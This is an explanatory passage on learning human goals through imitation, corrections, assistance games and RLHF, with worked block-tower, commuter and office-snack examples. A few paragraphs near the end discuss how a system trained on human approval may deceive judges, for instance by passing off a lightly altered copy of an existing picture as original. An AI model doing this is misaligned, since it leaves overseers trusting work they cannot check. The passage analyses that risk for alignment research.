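The paper recommends a pessimistic imitator, which gives an action less probability when it is unsure and asks a human for help. A policy that stays within a given divergence of this imitator is guaranteed to stay within the same divergence of the person herself. But such a policy may not exist. If the block-stacker had to keep its divergence from her below 2.5, it could neither build slowly nor fail every time. It would have to stop and call her over on every trial, which is safer than guessing but leaves her to stack the blocks herself.

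## What can be changed so that the learner pursues the goal and not the copy?

The robot that knocked its blocks down had almost never seen a tower built slowly, and it had little evidence about whether the person would prefer one to a collapse. She could build slowly herself, so that the robot has something it can copy, or give it other evidence about which results she prefers.

### Demonstrations the learner can copy

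Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* sets out Christiano's version of the first idea. As in adversarial imitation, the robot tries to fool a *classifier* that learns to tell its attempts from the person's. Here the person tries to fool it too, by looking like the robot while still doing the task. With the blocks, it might go like this:

1. The person builds quickly. The robot can't, so its towers fall, and the classifier learns that standing towers come from the person.
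2. The robot's training rewards it for passing as the person, so it begins to build slow towers, which stand.
3. The classifier learns that slow towers come from the robot. Without help, the robot would now go back to collapses, since she also has those now and then.
4. The person looks at what the classifier has learned, sees that her speed gives her away, and starts taking 10 seconds too.
5. A slow tower no longer shows who built it, so the robot can keep building them.

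The process stops when the classifier, the person or the robot can't improve any further. Ideally, this happens because the classifier can't tell the person and the robot apart. But the person may be unable to do the task in any way that looks like the robot, or the robot in any way that looks like her. In Christiano's example, the person can only walk and the robot can only crawl. Both can cross a room, but they have no method in common, so she can't teach the robot to do it through this process.

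The procedure needs no prior over preferences and no behaviour model, because the robot never infers a reward function. It relies on the person to know what counts as success and to achieve it every time. If 5% of her slow towers collapse, the robot learns to drop 5% of its own. If she were the commuter who misses her turning in the rain, the robot would learn to miss it too. Meeting halfway therefore handles differences in ability between the person and the robot, but it does not correct the person's errors.

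In return, it keeps much of the safety of copying. Training rewards the robot only for passing as a person doing the task, not for bringing about any result in the world. A person is very unlikely to do something catastrophic, so a classifier that can detect a catastrophe will treat one as evidence that the robot is acting.

The fourth step is probably the weakest. The person has to understand the classifier well enough to change her behaviour, and a neural network may give her little information about what to change. Christiano suggests giving her detailed feedback so that she can learn by trial and error, using a classifier that people can interpret, or training one to explain its classifications. She might also use AI assistants to work out how to do the task the robot's way. That would also help with the walking and crawling problem, but he is less confident that building up abilities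 this way would work than he is about a related scheme in which people approve a machine's actions.

The procedure also takes a lot of work, so Christiano proposes running it only occasionally once the robot is in use. On those occasions, the system pauses before the robot acts, and the person produces an action of her own without seeing the robot's choice. The classifier then guesses which action is hers, and the robot gains a point if the guess is wrong and loses one if it is right.

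Christiano reports no experiment and has said it is unclear whether the idea can work. He notes that researchers already do something similar informally when they choose tasks, and ways of doing them, that existing systems can imitate. The small language models that learned more from short solutions than long ones are a loose parallel.

### Corrections, instructions and the off switch

Instead of changing her demonstrations, the person could push the robot's arm, tell it what to do or switch it off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each of these as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody has listed the options. To learn from the choice, the robot needs to know what else she could have done. It also needs a *grounding*, written ψ, which turns each option into something the robot might do. The probability that she chooses option c is then

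P(c | r) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over all her options c′. This is the Boltzmann model again, and the learner combines it with a prior over rewards by Bayes' rule.

| Evidence | What the learner assumes she chose from | What her choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours shown to her | The one she picked |
| Demonstration | Everything she could have demonstrated | What she did |
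| Push | Every push she could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Off switch | Switching off or doing nothing | Stopping there, or carrying on as planned |
| Instruction | Every instruction she could have given | Any behaviour that fits the words |
| Praise or blame | Praise or blame | What the robot did, or what she expected it to do |

Each row is a different behaviour model, and a designer can get each one wrong separately. If a person tells a robot "do not go into the water", the robot can obey by standing still. But if she had wanted it to stand still, she would probably have said so, and the robot can work this out only if "stand still" is on its list of instructions she could have given. The last row reflects studies in which people praised and blamed a robot according to how well it did compared with their expectations. A robot that read blame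 as a low score on a fixed scale would misunderstand them.

The off switch shows how much can depend on the list. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner crosses a rug three times and its owner doesn't switch it off. If she minded, she would switch it off 95% of the time, and if she didn't mind, she would do so 5% of the time. Each crossing then multiplies the odds that she doesn't mind by 19, and three crossings multiply them by about 6,900. But this assumes she was watching. If there was only a 50% chance she was watching each time, the three crossings should multiply the odds by 6.4.

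Jeon and colleagues show that a learner can combine several kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, provided they are independent once the reward is fixed. The learner can also learn from which kind of evidence a person chooses to give. For example, someone who hits the off switch when they could have gently pushed the robot probably thinks it was about to do something very bad. Jeon and colleagues also warn that a robot with the wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

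The noise can also differ between kinds of evidence, since it is easier to say which of two parking manoeuvres is better than to perform one. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues compared a learner that always assumes β = 1 with one that first estimates β from tasks where it already knows the reward. They found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. For example, cycling is better for the commuter by 1, but one morning she takes the bus by mistake. A learner considering whether the bus might be better by 1 multiplies the odds of that by e^β, which is about 148 if it assumes β = 5 and 1.1 if it assumes β = 0.1. A β that is too low mostly makes the learner slow to reach conclusions.

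Estimating β also helped with some simulated people whose mistakes weren't random, such as those who were short-sighted, but not with those who were too optimistic about what would happen. In a study with seven real users, who gave demonstrations through awkward controls, the estimated β improved the rewards learned from demonstrations. It made no difference for comparisons, where the users made few mistakes. The gain was particularly large when the learner could choose which kind of evidence to ask for.

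Jeon and colleagues found that when a learner uses both demonstrations and comparisons, demonstrations are best at the start, when it knows little, and comparisons are best for refining the estimate afterward. Ghosal and colleagues later found that when people's choices are very noisy, comparisons are more informative than demonstrations, even if both are equally noisy. They concede a practical problem with their calibration step, which requires getting a person to pursue a reward the experimenter has chosen.

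However, no value of β can account for temptation, because temptation isn't random noise. *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) uses an economic model in which a person first decides which options to have available and then chooses among them, subject to temptation. If the learner models her as rational and ignores the temptation, it can't recover what she wanted in the first stage. Milli's remedy is to ask her which set of options she wants available.

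The office worker who takes sweets on 70% of days could be asked whether she would like both bowls put out or only the fruit. She has a reason to ask for only the fruit if she gives in to the sight of sweets, but not if she likes sweets and chooses noisily. The number of questions needed grows a little faster than the square of the number of items. The method still assumes that she foresees the temptation and chooses rationally between menus, but this is more plausible than the assumption it replaces.

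Milli applies a similar approach to Twitter, where it is hard to tell how much a click or a reply reflects what a user values. She assumes that one rare signal, a user asking not to see something, is strong evidence of what the user values, and uses it to learn how to interpret the other signals. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, but it is only about one button.

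### When the person knows that the learner is learning

Ordinary IRL assumes that the demonstrator acts as she would if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that this rules out teaching. Someone who makes her morning coffee efficiently won't show the robot where she keeps the spare coffee. In their game, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the shared reward depends on a number θ that only the human knows, though both players know the prior probability of each value. The robot's goal is always to do what is good for the human, so learning that she wants coffee doesn't make it try to get coffee for itself.

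In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The human first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52.

| How she acts | She makes | The robot makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| As if she were alone | 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 47.8 |
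| To teach the robot | 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |

If she made two paperclips, the robot would learn only that θ is above a half. The average value of θ would then be 0.75, so making 90 paperclips would look best. By making one of each instead, she loses 0.04 on what she makes but gains more than 3 from what the robot does next. This works even with an ordinary IRL learner, which assumes she is acting as if alone. It would conclude that θ is exactly a half, since only then would one of each be a best choice.

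Teaching is worthwhile in this example only if θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, so the gain averaged over every θ is small, from 69 to about 69.3. The advantage is easier to see in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulation of a robot navigating a grid. When an expert went straight to the best spot, the robot learned little besides where that spot was. The robot's estimate improved when it was shown a teaching route that passed through both high-reward areas.

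The person now has a reason to depart from the behaviour that IRL assumes, so the learner needs a model of how she teaches. But that model can mislead the learner when the person isn't teaching. If a man who loves paperclips makes one paperclip and one staple out of habit, a robot that mistakes this for a lesson will make far too many staples. The obvious precaution is to assume that he isn't teaching. Milli proves that, in any game where both sides get the same payoff, it is more robust to assume that the human simply pursues the reward than to assume that the human is teaching. Her experiments with human data support this result.

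For some years, solving these games took too much computation for anything but small examples. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation exponentially and removed the requirement that the human be rational. But the designer still has to supply some other model of the human. Milli makes the same point about *assistance games*, the more general name for this approach.

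*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to a much larger problem. Its assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft without being shown the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. A neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next action, and the assistant uses these predictions to search for helpful moves.

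To train it, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated player, so they compared several behaviour models with real people. In the table, prediction error measures how poorly a model predicted the actions of people building alone, and the last column gives the average share of a house finished after 10 minutes.

| Model of the player | Prediction error | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
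| Maximises reward, with some randomness | 12.23 | 99% |
| Maximises reward by planning ahead | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitates recorded players | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates recorded players and plans ahead | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The model in the first row, which approximates Boltzmann rationality, was the worst predictor. The purely imitative model predicted single actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind real builders. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the combination in the fourth row.

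With that simulated player, the trained assistant cut the number of building actions the player needed from 245 to 179. Real people also needed significantly fewer actions than they did alone. They rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate that helper. If the assistant built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant would remove the rest.

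This is the best evidence here that a learner can pursue a person's goal without copying the person, but the conditions were favourable. The prior came from a collection of houses like the ones in the test. The behaviour model came from 18 recorded sessions in which five people built houses from plans the researchers had given them, so the researchers knew the reward. Nobody can give a learner similar recordings of people pursuing known values.

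Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare their method with the full procedure now used to train language models, which is hard to apply to the game. In future work, they propose using assistance games for language models, with one model playing the user and another judging whether the task was done. The behaviour model would then be a language model imitating a person.

### Judging results instead of copying them

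On Arbital, Christiano suggests that when exact imitation fails, the learner should instead maximise something, such as a reward function inferred from behaviour or the score that a human rater gives to its actions. Ratings have an advantage in the block tower example, because a person who never builds slowly can still say whether a slowly built tower is better than a collapsed one.

Developers use ratings of this kind to train language models, in a procedure called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People choose which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer. A *reward model*, usually a neural network, learns to predict these choices. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with higher predicted rewards.

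As with the courier's rankings, the usual formula for the comparisons is the Boltzmann model with two options. If responses A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, dividing the top and bottom by exp(β r_A) gives a simpler form:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β r_A) / (exp(β r_A) + exp(β r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Both of the requirements of IRL come back with it.

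The behaviour model is the assumption that raters prefer better responses and make only random errors. Suppose that of two equally good answers, raters pick the longer one 70% of the time because it looks more thorough. With β = 1, a reward model that fits their choices scores the longer answer 0.85 higher, the same gap as between sweets and fruit. The language model then learns to write longer answers.

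Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that pooling the ratings of many people adds another problem. Suppose three raters compare a short answer, a detailed one and a funny one. The first ranks them in that order, the second prefers detailed, then funny, then short, and the third prefers funny, then short, then detailed. Two out of three prefer short to detailed, detailed to funny, and funny to short. No set of rewards can reproduce these preferences, and the best fit gives all three answers the same reward, which predicts an even split on every comparison.

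The prior matters because raters see only a small fraction of possible responses. If a response is unlike any they have compared, its reward depends on which reward functions the network learns most easily, a prior that no designer writes down. A language model trained to get high rewards may produce responses of this unfamiliar kind.

The exact-copying result also has a counterpart here. Suppose training maximises the predicted reward plus the entropy of the responses. The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r), so the odds that it writes A rather than B are exp(r_A − r_B). With β = 1, these are also the odds that a rater prefers A to B. If raters choose A 73% of the time, the trained model writes A 2.7 times as often as B. The model has therefore copied the raters' judgements, including their errors, instead of copying their actions as an imitator would.

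Swamy and colleagues prove more generally that learning a reward and maximising it produces the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the comparisons, provided that the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. Under further assumptions, the same holds when training also keeps the policy close to its starting point, as it usually does.

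Learning a reward first does help in practice. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise text with and without this step, using the same data, starting model and optimiser, and the models trained on a learned reward wrote better summaries. Of the explanations they tested, the best supported was that recognising a good summary is easier than writing one. A simple reward function can describe good summaries, and training finds simple functions more readily. When the model is then trained on the learned reward, it only has to consider policies that are best for some simple reward. Consistent with this explanation, a reward model much smaller than the language model picked out good summaries almost as well as one of the same size.

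On this account, RLHF works better than direct fitting because it has an unstated prior in favour of simple rewards. This prior can stop a learner from reproducing the raters' odd or inconsistent judgements, but it protects much less against simple biases, such as a preference for longer answers.

Christiano objects to judging because the learner may know about a flaw that the judge misses. In his example, a system asked to draw an original picture copies an existing one with a few changes. Even a cleverer judge may not notice, because the system needed to look at only one picture, while the judge might have to search every existing picture to detect the copying. If judges like the copy, training will encourage more copying. Laidlaw and colleagues likewise note that a system has an incentive to deceive people who can be fooled into approving unhelpful actions.

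The usual reply is to let the judge see how the system produced its work. If the system looked at a particular painting while drawing, the developers can show her that painting. This is harder if the system memorised the painting in training, because there may be no single step to show her. Christiano also considers training the system to explain its work to the judge. But an honest explanation will sometimes lower the system's score, so explaining honestly conflicts with scoring well, and he thinks resolving this would need a new training method.

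Meeting halfway has the same difficulty, because its classifier may also fail to recognise a copied picture. Developers can't show the classifier how the picture was made, since that would reveal whether the person or the machine made it. IRL also has this difficulty if the inferred reward function scores finished behaviour, as a judge does.

### Keeping more than one explanation of behaviour

None of the learners in this section keeps a full range of behaviour models in play. Ghosal and colleagues' learner settles on one β for each kind of evidence. Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant is uncertain about the house but trains with one model of the player. A learner could instead give a probability to each pair of a reward function R and a planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann's term for the way a person turns wants into behaviour:

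P(R, p | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R, p) × P(R, p)

It would then look for actions that do reasonably well under all the likely pairs, and ask for help when they disagree.

Suppose the office robot assigns a 60% probability to the woman valuing sweets 0.85 more than fruit and choosing noisily, and a 40% probability to her valuing fruit 2 more than sweets but being tempted. It can also ask her in the morning, before she sees the bowls. Assume that she answers correctly and that the interruption makes her worse off by 0.1. The table gives the value of each plan compared with always bringing fruit.

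| What the robot does | If she is noisy | If she is tempted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brings sweets | 0.85 | −2 | −0.29 |
| Brings fruit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks, then brings what she says | 0.75 | −0.1 | 0.41 |

A robot that kept only the most likely explanation would bring sweets, which is the worst of the three options on average. A robot that keeps both explanations has a reason to ask her. If fruit were the better choice under both, it could bring fruit without asking.

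This protection works only if the list includes a roughly correct explanation. Suppose the office moves the sweets into an opaque jar. If her choices are noisy, she should still take sweets on 70% of days, and if she is tempted, on, say, 50%. But neither explanation is true. She prefers fruit but usually takes whatever the colleague beside her is having, which turns out to be sweets on 62% of days.

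The noisy explanation fits 62% slightly better, and this small advantage builds up with each afternoon the robot watches. If it watches for 100 afternoons before it starts work, the odds on that explanation will typically have risen from 1.5 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Asking is worthwhile only while the chance that she is tempted is above 5%, so at those odds the robot still asks. After 250 afternoons the odds will be about 56 to 1, and the extra evidence will have made the robot less helpful, because it now brings sweets every day without asking.

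As a safeguard, the robot can check whether even the best explanation on its list fits well. Over 250 afternoons, the noisy explanation predicts sweets on about 175 and the robot sees about 155, a gap that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The robot should conclude that it is missing something and ask someone. Freedman and colleagues similarly suggest that a robot that may be wrong about a person's options could look for choices that seem unrealistic given its list of those options, and check the list with her.

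But a check of fit can't detect a wrong explanation that predicts her behaviour perfectly, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that there is one for every reward function. The designer could also add habit as a catch-all explanation, which would keep the robot from becoming overconfident when its other explanations fail. But habit can fit any frequencies, so if the designer gives it too much weight, the robot will attribute everything she does to habit and learn nothing about her from watching. The designer has to choose the weight because her behaviour can't determine it.
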